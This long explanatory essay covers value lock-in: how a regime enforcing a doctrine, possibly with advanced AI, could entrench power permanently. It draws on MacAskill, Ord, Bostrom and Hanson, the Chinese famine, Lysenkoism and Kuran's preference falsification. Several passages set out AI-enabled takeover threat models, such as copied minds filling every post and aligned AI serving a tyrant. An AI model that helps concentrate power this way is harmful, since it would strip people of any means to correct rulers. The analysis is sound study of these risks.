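# Value lock-in through enforced doctrine and the permanent concentration of power

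## What it would mean for a doctrine to become permanent

Value lock-in is the idea that the values of those in power could stop changing, so that values outside a narrow set would almost never gain power again. Philosophers and AI researchers who study the long-term future discuss it mostly in connection with tyranny. Rulers have often declared one set of beliefs true and punished doubters, but rulers die, rivals invade and successors change course. New technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence, might remove all of these ways for a doctrine to end, and a mistaken doctrine could then do harm that nobody could ever put right.

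The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example of this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have lived on indefinitely and made enough copies of himself to fill every seat on the Politburo (the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party) and every post in the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely unless someone outside it interfered.

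A Politburo made up of copies of Stalin probably wouldn't be peaceful, because each copy might want power for himself. The copies would make the regime secure only if they shared a cause, not just a temperament. MacAskill is interested in the cause because he thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular person or regime.

### The terms

A doctrine here is a set of beliefs and values that a regime declares true and binding on everyone, and enforces by punishing dissent and controlling what people can learn and say. Many dictators do some of this but care only about staying in office, whereas a totalitarian regime also seeks to control all social life and belief. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, distinguishes totalitarian regimes by the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state,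 secured through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology.

Entrenchment means that a holder of power makes its own removal less likely, for any length of time. A president who fills the electoral commission with friends has entrenched himself, perhaps for one more term. Lock-in is the extreme case of entrenchment. Value drift, which works in the opposite direction, is unplanned change over time in the values of a person, an institution or an AI system, as when each generation of officials believes the founding texts a little less than the last.

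In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They leave superintelligence aside because they think their argument does not need it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses a slightly lower threshold, AI that can do almost all human labour. The lower threshold may be the relevant one for a dictator, who needs to replace soldiers, censors and judges but not every kind of worker. Alignment, another term from AI research, means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its makers or owners intend. Those goals need not be good, so an AI system aligned with a tyrant would faithfully carry out the tyranny.

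### What counts as lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord brought the term "lock-in" into wide use in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-run future. By his definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that defining lock-in as the impossibility of change leaves open who must be unable to make the change. If the rulers count, the regime of copied Stalins is not locked in, because they could dissolve it at any time, even though they never will. If only the subjects count, many ordinary dictatorships look locked in, including some that will be gone in ten years. The question is harder for minds built to dislike a certain change, because it is unclear whether an AI guard that cannot want reform has the option of reform.

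So they define lock-in by what an observer could predict. An important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if two things hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

Global value lock-in is the special case in which the locked-in feature is the values of powerful actors. Before the event, these actors might end up with many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it. The definition also includes a lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

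The uncertainty in question is that of a hypothetical, very well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats things like the weather and the DNA of future people as random. A ruler's boasts therefore don't count as evidence, and a "Thousand-Year Reich" is locked in only if this observer would expect it to last a thousand years.

Their definition has problems too. They acknowledge that it does not distinguish a rash decision to make someone's current best guess about the good society permanent from the settled views of people who have reflected for a long time and probably won't change their minds, but would still listen to a good argument. Both reduce uncertainty, but only the rash decision resembles tyranny. The definition is also very broad. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event, and so does the departure of many independent groups into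 space in different directions if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible, even though this might preserve more variety than any other outcome.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but argues that the term is awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, while the cases he most wants to describe involve powerful people who could leave and keep choosing not to. Defining it as a persistent state does not help much, because a loose standard of persistence includes cases that nobody has in mind, and a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. An event can also shape much of the future without making any particular state permanent. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building aligned superintelligence, its form of government might change dramatically over the following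 centuries, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously. There is also no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable".

He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. This concept is more careful than "lock-in". But the older term does little harm when describing a doctrine that a regime enforces, as long as readers remember that lock-in comes in degrees and that a ruler whose power is locked in may be able to reverse it.

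### Three kinds of irreversibility

People who call the harm of such a regime irreversible may mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

People who call a doctrine permanent may mean that it has done irreversible harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population, according to 80,000 Hours. The regime's fall could not undo those deaths. A regime can also destroy a people or a language, which no later reform can restore. This kind of harm requires neither lock-in nor AI, and nobody disputes that regimes with an enforced doctrine have caused it.

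A permanent doctrine may be a trap, meaning a harmful state of society that people cannot escape. Whether a regime is a trap depends on how long it lasts, which nobody can know for certain at the start. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global totalitarian takeover, assisted by AI, that seems highly likely to be permanent. Someone judging it shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was. They therefore could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, if that term means that most of the future's value is in fact lost. Greaves considers two other definitions, the loss of expected value and the loss of humanity's potential, and suggests that they are equivalent on the best reading of "potential". Calling a regime a trap is a claim about probabilities, because nobody will ever observe its permanence.

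Or they may mean a better future that has gone out of reach. This is closest to Ord's concern. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". People might live comfortably under a permanent doctrine, and the loss would be everything they and their descendants never got to try. This loss could remain even after the regime fell, if the regime had used up or given away something the better future required.

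Lock-in can make the future worse without destroying all of its value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If an open future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95, so accepting it is worse even though it removes the extinction risk. The figures are invented, and one could easily choose others that favour the government, but they show how a mild doctrine could do great damage if it lasted long enough, without anything its subjects would recognise as a catastrophe.

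### Who wants the dystopia

Ord calls the worst outcome short of extinction or collapse an unrecoverable dystopia, a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He groups these worlds by who wants them.

In an undesired dystopia, everyone would prefer to live differently, but the structure of their society makes it almost impossible to coordinate on a change. The essayist Scott Alexander invented an extreme case with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen obeys despite hating the system. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the society it wants on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, but they are mistaken because it falls far short of what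 they could have had.

An enforced doctrine starts out as the wish of a few, but it may not stay that way. If enough people, including the rulers, hide their doubts out of fear, a doctrine could outlive the last person who believes it, and the result would be close to Alexander's case. A doctrine could also move towards the desired kind. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced AI would rule over a population that endorses him, because he could design most of its members to do so. Such a ruler would not need surveillance or secret police, since the enforcement would have taken place once, at the design stage, so a permanent dictatorship might not be totalitarian.

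### Takeover and competition

Values might also stop changing without any ruler. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that MacAskill conflates two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation from its commands. In the other, nobody takes over, but as many actors compete in a stable environment, the values that are best at surviving and spreading become the most common.

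Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer or the subject of farmers, though no one had decided on this outcome.

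The argument about enforced doctrine concerns takeover, but in practice this danger is hard to separate from that of an evolutionary future, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Assadi lists three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a technology that makes defence much easier than attack. A world government is also the most useful thing that a would-be permanent ruler could capture. Hanson objects that MacAskill's proposals for limiting competition between values would require central powers strong enough to cause the takeover MacAskill fears. This warning seems right, but it does not settle which danger is greater, and Hanson's own preference for competition rests partly on his doubt that any single power is likely to take over. He points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal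 and that their values change a great deal anyway.

The endpoint of a successful takeover is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and solve other global coordination problems. He worries that a bad one, unlike a failing state today, would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as an example to its reformers.

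A singleton need not lead to lock-in, since a democratic world republic might keep revising its values for as long as it existed. A dictatorship might also lock in its doctrine at home without ruling the world, as long as it could keep a stable share of global power.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A ruler, a party or some other holder of power enforces a doctrine that contains a grave error, either about how the world works or about what is worth wanting.
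2. Enforcement blocks correction. People who see the error cannot safely say so, and people who could act on it never hear of it.
3. New technology removes the usual internal causes of collapse, such as the death of the leader, the disloyalty of soldiers and officials, and successors with other ideas (the cause that the economist Bryan Caplan ranks highest for ideological change in the Soviet Union and China).
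4. No rival remains that could defeat the regime, outgrow it or show its subjects a better life.
5. Each period of secure rule gives the regime the means to secure a longer one, so its hold lengthens without limit.

If all five steps hold, society is trapped in an error that lasts about as long as civilisation does, and it loses the better future it could have had.

The first step matters more than it may seem to, because permanence is not bad in itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might reasonably want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. The harm comes from the error together with the loss of any means to find it. The second step has to apply to the ruler as well as the ruled, because a dictator who can still change his mind could abandon the doctrine. *Beyond Existential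 Risk* gives two reasons to doubt that he would. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or he might suspect that learning it would change him and choose never to find out.

Steps three and four are claims about what technology would allow. Finnveden and his co-authors state that they are arguing for feasibility, given AGI. They say little about whether anyone would want to build such a regime, so someone could accept every technical claim in their paper and still think the outcome improbable.

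The last step is a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that the leaders of a world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use the decade to make a further 20 years very probable, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. They could continue this way indefinitely without ever having to plan or announce permanent rule.

But a regime that will very probably survive each stage will still probably fall if there are enough stages. Suppose a regime has ruled for ten years and has a 90% chance of surviving each doubling of its age. Its chance of surviving ten doublings, or about 10,000 years, is about 35%. Its chance of surviving twenty, or roughly ten million years, is about 12%. If the risk at each doubling stays constant, the chance of lasting forever is zero, so a regime has any chance of lasting forever only if that risk keeps shrinking, and quickly.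 Still, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would call it lock-in well before ten million years, and a 12% chance of lasting that long is high for a regime whose odds of surviving the next doubling never improved.

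## How suppressing dissent turns error into catastrophe

The claim that enforcing a doctrine stops people from correcting mistakes is much older than the worry about AI. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper each defended a version of it, and their arguments have different weaknesses.

### Kant on binding the next age

Kant, in *An Answer to the Question* (1784), his essay on what enlightenment is, considers a group of clergymen who want to swear an oath to an unalterable set of doctrines, so that they can act as guardians over the people forever. He thinks such a contract is void, even if the supreme power in the state ratifies it. His premises are roughly these:

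1. Human nature has a purpose, which is to extend and correct what people know.
2. A law is legitimate only if a people could impose it on itself.
3. A people could accept a fixed creed for a short, specified period, as long as scholars stayed free to criticise it in print. It could not accept a creed that nobody may publicly question, even for one lifetime, because that would cancel a stage of its own progress and harm its descendants.
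4. A monarch's authority to make laws comes from the people's collective will, so he cannot impose on them what they could not impose on themselves.

A reader who doubts that human nature has a purpose can replace the first premise with a weaker one, that people in the future will probably know things we don't and never agreed to give up using that knowledge. The argument still works, but its conclusion is about what people have a right to do. Kant says that later generations are entitled to reject the agreement, and he assumes they will be able to. But a regime that controls the schools, the presses and the police can enforce the agreement even if it is invalid.

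Kant otherwise demands little. He accepts that an officer must obey orders, a citizen must pay his taxes and a clergyman must teach the creed of the church that employs him, provided that each may publish his criticisms as a scholar. He even praises Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch, for letting his subjects argue as long as they obeyed. On this view, an undemocratic state can still correct its errors as long as it allows public criticism.

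### Mill on infallibility and persecution

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), starts from the possibility that the suppressed opinion is true. The people suppressing it deny this, but they are fallible. When they stop everyone else from hearing the opinion, they treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill concludes that anyone who silences discussion assumes their own infallibility.

Mill argues that we may act on a belief because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed. This is his answer to the objection that governments may levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that could be wrong, so they may also ban opinions they think dangerous. A government that imposes a bad tax can still leave critics free to show that the tax is bad, but if it bans criticism of a belief, it loses its reason for trusting that belief.

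"Infallibility" seems too strong a word for what a censor assumes. He could admit that he may be wrong and still ban an opinion because he expects open dispute to end in bloodshed. Mill makes the good reply that the usefulness of a belief is as disputable as its truth and needs just as much discussion, but this doesn't show that the censor thinks he can't be wrong. The argument about permanent doctrines needs only a more modest claim, which still holds, that a ruler who bans criticism loses his best evidence about whether his doctrine is right.

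Good intentions don't stop a ruler from persecuting dissenters. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considers the gentlest of philosophers and rulers. Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would break society apart.

Mill argues that suppression can defeat the truth, and he calls the belief that truth wins in the end a "pleasant falsehood". By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it every time. Even after Luther, persistent persecution rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. Mill thinks Christianity survived in Rome only because the persecutions were short and far apart. Truth's one real advantage is that people can rediscover it, however many times authorities extinguish it. Sooner or later someone will revive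 it when persecution is weak, and it will grow too strong to suppress.

Mill's examples are mostly religious movements, and people still dispute which of those were right, so the examples show only that force can suppress opinions, not that it can suppress truths. But his account of rediscovery is useful because it depends on two conditions that could fail. Someone must be able to think of the idea again, and enforcement must lapse somewhere for long enough. A global regime that never relaxed enforcement would remove the second condition, and a regime that controlled what everyone could learn might come close to removing the first.

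### Popper on removing rulers

Popper was more concerned with rulers than with opinions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he complains that political philosophers since Plato have asked who should rule. The natural answer, "the best" or "the wisest", is useless because nobody can reliably find such people or keep them wise. He proposes asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He divides governments into those that the ruled can remove without bloodshed, which he calls democracies, and those that they can remove only by a successful revolution, and so in most cases cannot remove at all.

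Popper's premises imply that a state needs some way to dismiss its rulers. But dismissing them may not correct a mistaken doctrine, since the voters may believe it too. Popper accepts this in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988). He claims only that a vote to dismiss the government is the best procedure anyone has found so far, not that majorities are usually right. Voters who have lived through a party's time in power have at least felt the effects of its policies.

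He goes further and claims that even a bad policy in a democracy is preferable to submission to a wise and benevolent tyranny, as long as people can still work for peaceful change. Acting on this preference could do a lot of harm over five years. It looks much better over a century, because voters can repeal the bad policy and nobody can guarantee that the next tyrant will be wise.

Kant, Mill and Popper leave open the empirical question of whether a regime needs critics to correct its mistakes. Hunger and defeat also expose mistakes, and perhaps they would force a regime to change course even if no one dared to speak.

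### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

In 1958, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise Chinese farming and rapidly industrialise the country. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths, most of them in the countryside.

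By the end of the 1950s the Chinese state controlled how people grew, stored and ate their food. It banned private markets and private grain stores, fed peasants in communal kitchens, and stopped them from leaving to look for food elsewhere. If the planners misjudged a harvest, the peasants had no other source of food.

Harvests fell by about 15% per person in 1959, partly because of the weather and partly because the campaign had moved workers from the fields into industry. But Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, rural China still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, well above the 804 they estimate were needed to prevent mass death. The state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, several times the recorded share, for the average to fall below that level. So the deaths must have come from very unequal access to food.

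The researchers compared 19 provinces, which held 77% of the population, to find out where food was missing. Because officials had exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap, they estimated each province's grain output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors affected output in other years. They then compared the estimates with deaths in the following year, holding total and urban population constant. They found no clear relationship in normal years, but during the famine, provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates. Data from 511 counties showed a similar pattern. In the 1990 census, places with good conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors from the famine years.

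It is strange for people to starve where the most food grows. Meng and colleagues explain it by the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, using harvests from two or more years earlier, and it took a larger share from the more productive regions. They illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive:

| | Region A | Region B | City |
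|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest (tons) | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 | none |
| Left to eat after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | about 134 |

People starve in region A, the better farming region, although the country has 336 tons of food and needs only 300. A state that adjusted its quotas after the harvest could have fed everyone. By an admittedly crude calculation, the failure to adjust quotas accounts for 32–43% of the deaths in the real famine.

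These results suggest that doctrine alone did not cause the famine. Meng and colleagues also measured how zealously each province had pursued the Great Leap, using indicators such as attendance at communal dining halls and the size of the political purges of 1957. Zeal explained very little of the difference in deaths between provinces. One might also expect slow, rigid quotas in a huge, poor country with bad roads and few telephones, where officials often needed more than a year to establish the size of a harvest. The quotas also had a sensible purpose, because local leaders had reasons to hide grain to feed their villages or exaggerate the harvest to advance their careers, and a fixed quota made such lies less useful.

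But comparing provinces can't detect the effect of something they all shared, such as a leadership that had stopped listening. The purges of 1957 had sent many statisticians away for re-education, so the government had to wait even longer than usual for accurate figures. Mao cut the meetings of the Standing Committee, the handful of men who made nearly all decisions about grain, from twice a week to six times a year. He and his followers refused to believe local leaders who reported low harvests.

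In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai raised the possibility of famine, the only high-level leader known to have done so. Many of his colleagues denied that harvests had fallen and argued that, if they had, villages must have been too lax in enforcing collectivisation. By that reasoning, a bad harvest justified more of the policy that had helped to cause it. Mao dismissed Peng and launched a new campaign against "rightists" in the party. That autumn the state took a share of the harvest about 28% higher than the year before, and deaths peaked the following spring. Meng and colleagues think that if the leaders had believed Peng, they could have taken less grain and reduced the number of deaths, as they had about three months to act.

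In 1957 Mao warned officials not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants. Two years later he was repeating it himself, and people could not safely tell him so.

A rival explanation puts more weight on ambition. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were only alternate members and stood to gain a great deal from promotion. They reported that the alternate members took about 3% more excess grain, and that political rank alone could explain nearly 17% of the excess death rate. These figures need caution because the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors, including inaccurate descriptions of the statistical models behind some of its estimates. Kung (2014),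 in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and again found a difference in how much grain they took. This is some support, though Kung also co-wrote the earlier paper.

If career incentives did matter, they help explain how enforcement works, rather than being an alternative explanation for the famine. Officials didn't have to believe the doctrine to starve their provinces, because the party promoted people who delivered grain and punished people who brought bad news.

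The famine also counts against the strongest version of the claim that enforcement blocks correction, because the regime eventually corrected itself. From the summer of 1960 it sent workers back to their villages, let households cook their own food again and sometimes ignored the black market. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain into the countryside, drawing down 30 million tons of reserves, and began to import more grain than it exported. It never tried the most extreme policies again. All this happened under Mao, years before China changed course after his death. But the correction came only after a large share of the victims had died, and the regime protected the doctrine by playing down the number of deaths and publicly blaming bad weather and corrupt officials.

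### Would a free press have prevented it?

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. The government and the voters both learn from newspapers where people are going hungry, so a government that wants to survive the next election has to act. Sen mainly compares China with India, which had terrible famines under British rule but has had none on a comparable scale since independence. He also often cites a 1962 speech in which Mao himself told party officials that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below.

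The mechanism fits the Chinese case well. A free press could not have sped up the counting of the harvest, but it could have reported empty kitchens in the winter of 1959, months before the government responded. The historical pattern is less decisive than it looks. By Meng and colleagues' count, more than 60% of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in non-market economies, chiefly China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. Those states had no free press, but they had also abolished the private grain trade, so it is hard to separate the harm done by censorship from that done by central planning. Critics of Sen also point to deaths from hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments and some press freedom.

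Sen qualified his own argument in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze observed that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause as many extra deaths every eight years or so as the whole Chinese famine. Open discussion seems to correct some kinds of error far better than others. India's free press was good at exposing a sudden famine but much worse at forcing action on chronic malnutrition.

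### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Some of the Great Leap's farming methods, such as planting seeds very close together, came from the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He denied that genes existed and claimed that farmers could change the heredity of crops by changing their growing conditions. His promises of quick gains in yield appealed to Stalin, and he presented his theory as the properly Marxist one. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist and an opponent of Lysenko. Vavilov died in prison in 1943.

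The ban on genetics came in August 1948, when Lysenko told a session of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Geneticists lost their posts, laboratories closed, and schools and universities taught Lysenko's theory instead. Open research on heredity largely stopped for about sixteen years, while scientists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and began to decipher the genetic code.

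Poor harvests didn't end the ban, because Lysenko could always blame the weather or the farmers. Mill thought that people learn from experience only if they can discuss what it means, since "very few facts are able to tell their own story". The ban ended because people the regime could not easily silence opposed it, and then because the leader changed. Physicists had unusual freedom because the state needed nuclear weapons, and some let geneticists work in their institutes. In 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke in the Academy of Sciences against the election of one of Lysenko's allies. A few months later Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko after Stalin's death, fell from power, and in 1965 Lysenko lost control of the Academy's genetics institute. Soviet biologists could then catch up by reading what foreigners had published.

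Scientists in a world state would have had no foreign genetics to read. But the treatment of the physicists suggests that a regime will tolerate some independent thought where mistakes would threaten its own power, so not every error will last. The errors most likely to last are those that hurt only the regime's subjects and those about what is worth wanting, since the latter may never cause a crop or a bomb to fail.

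### Wrongs that open societies commit

Open societies have also done terrible things for a very long time. Britain had a parliament and a lively press while its merchants shipped millions of Africans across the Atlantic. The United States kept slavery for more than seventy years after writing freedom of speech into its constitution. Anyone who claims that free discussion corrects errors has to explain why it took so long in these cases.

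Part of the answer is that these societies were not open on the question of slavery. Enslaved people, who knew most about it, could not vote and could rarely publish. Many Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writing or teach enslaved people to read, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. In Britain, abolitionists could campaign freely. They began to organise on a large scale in 1787, and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807 and an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his life story in 1789, gave readers evidence that slave owners would have preferred to hide.

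This answer has limits, because the case for free discussion would be empty if we dismissed every counterexample by saying the society wasn't really open. Even in Britain, the campaign against slavery took nearly fifty years, after more than two centuries of slave trading, and the United States needed a civil war. A fairer claim is that openness gives people a chance to correct a moral error, though they may take a shamefully long time to use it.

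Enforcing a doctrine makes errors last longer. Suppose an open society has a 20% chance per decade of recognising and ending some grave wrong. On average, the wrong will last about 50 years. If a regime punishes anyone who points it out, and the chance falls to 2%, the average rises to 500 years. These numbers are made up, but they show how the same mistake can do ten times as much harm. Enforcement can therefore cause a catastrophe even if correction remains possible. If the chance fell close to zero, the wrong would be practically permanent.

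Enforcing a doctrine probably does the most harm when the doctrine is morally wrong. A false belief about wheat produces bad harvests, which somebody may eventually trace to the belief. But the evidence that a practice is cruel or a way of life impoverished comes largely from the people who suffer under it and those who argue on their behalf, and a regime silences them first.

### If the doctrine is true

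A defender of enforcement can still argue that some doctrines are true, and that no one would lose anything if a regime made it impossible to bring back slavery or to doubt that slavery was wrong.

Mill argues that suppressing dissent does harm even when the official doctrine is true. People who never hear a true belief challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They won't know the reasons for it and couldn't defend it against even a weak objection, so they may abandon it quickly if they ever do hear it debated. This should worry a regime that wants a true doctrine to survive. But the harm is small compared with a famine, and someone who was certain of having the right doctrine might reasonably accept it.

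Anyone inside a regime that enforces a doctrine would struggle to be certain the doctrine is true, because they would hear no serious objections to it even if it were false. Mill adds that opposing doctrines more often share the truth between them than one is wholly right. A doctrine that covers all of social life, as a totalitarian one does, almost certainly contains mistakes.

A society can make some laws very hard to change without suppressing dissent. A constitution can forbid slavery and require a huge majority to amend the ban, while leaving anyone free to argue that the ban is mistaken. People would still be protected from slavery during the debate, and hearing the arguments would remind them why the ban exists.

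## What enforcement does to people's beliefs

A regime that punishes dissent controls what people say, but it may not change what they think. Its doctrine can collapse within weeks if people only pretend to accept it, but may outlive the regime if they come to believe it.

### Why a hated regime can look secure

People engage in preference falsification when they say in public what they don't believe in private, because they fear the consequences of dissent. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He points out that a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure sixteen months before he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older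 men like himself would not live to see the revolution in Russia.

In Kuran's model, a government and an opposition compete for public support. Each person has a private preference *x*, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference *y*, the position they take in front of others. Both lie between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's). A person chooses *y* to get the largest total of two benefits:

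*V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)*

*R* is the benefit of being known to support a side, which grows with the number of people already on that side. *N* is the benefit of integrity, which shrinks as the gap between a person's public and private positions widens. The formula omits the benefit of living under a better government because one ordinary person has almost no influence on who governs.

So each person has a tipping point, the size the opposition must reach before they are better off joining it than staying loyal. Granovetter (1978) had already called this a "threshold" in his work on riots, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. People who hate the regime have lower thresholds than people who like it.

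Suppose that a town has ten people, and each will protest only after seeing a certain number of others protest:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on Monday | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Threshold on Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

On Monday, A is the only one of ten people to protest. B and C each have a threshold of 2, meaning they would join if they saw two protesters. They see just one, so they stay at home, and so does everybody else. Overnight B argues with a policeman, and her threshold falls to 1. On Tuesday she joins A, which brings out C, then D, and so on until nine people are in the street. J stays at home because he would need to see ten others and there are only nine. The average threshold has fallen from 4.7 to 4.6, so an opinion poll would have shown almost no change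 even if everyone had answered honestly.

The number of discontented people may matter less than how their thresholds are spread, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will. Macy and Evtushenko discuss a crowd of 100 people with thresholds running from 0 to 99, in which everyone ends up joining. But if everyone in a crowd has a threshold of 1, nobody joins because nobody will go first.

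The Center for History and New Media's *Simulating the Velvet Revolution*, a classroom exercise, has students act out a similar cascade with playing cards. At first, one student dissents and no one follows. The teacher then lowers every threshold by one, to represent the news in 1989 that Soviet troops were less likely to intervene. Soon the whole class is dissenting, including the students with the highest cards, who liked the old regime and now have to hide it. A revolution can thus replace one set of false preferences with another. Kuran thinks this helps explain why revolutionary governments, having seen how fast support for the last government disappeared, quickly turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution.

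In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same idea to Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising. The theory fits these cases well, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. After any revolution or failed protest, one can find a set of thresholds that would have produced that outcome. The theory also has to explain why cascades are so rare, a question that *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) examines with computer simulations.

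A regime that wants to last is in danger because it cannot measure its own support. It could use surveillance to find out more accurately what people think, or it could make sure that enough of them sincerely support it. It would not need to convince everyone. If schools in the town of ten had turned C, D and E into believers who would never protest, B would still have joined A on Tuesday, but nobody would have followed them.

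Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, but silence might change them over time. Living Economics, an economics teaching site, describes how an "unthinkable" idea can become "unthought". People who never hear anyone argue that women should have the same education as men may never consider the possibility. If that happens often, a regime that only enforces silence will, a generation later, rule people who believe its doctrine.

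### What schools and propaganda can do

Researchers have used several natural experiments to test whether enforcement changes people's beliefs. One of the best is *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017), which studied a reform of Chinese high-school textbooks. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, and government documents stated which attitudes the reform was meant to produce. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those from the same province who had just missed them, allowing for changes that affected all provinces. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more likely to see China's political system as democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed.

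Both groups lived under the same government when they answered the survey, so the difference between them can't easily be explained by students in Beijing saying what they think the authorities want to hear. But the new textbooks may have taught students which answers were expected, rather than changing their minds.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) draws on national surveys from 1996 and 2006 with about 5,300 respondents. The Nazi regime had been gone for half a century, and expressing hatred of Jews now drew social disapproval, so respondents had reason to hide such views rather than invent them. Among people who had grown up under the Nazis, the share of committed anti-Semites was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole. The effect was largest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

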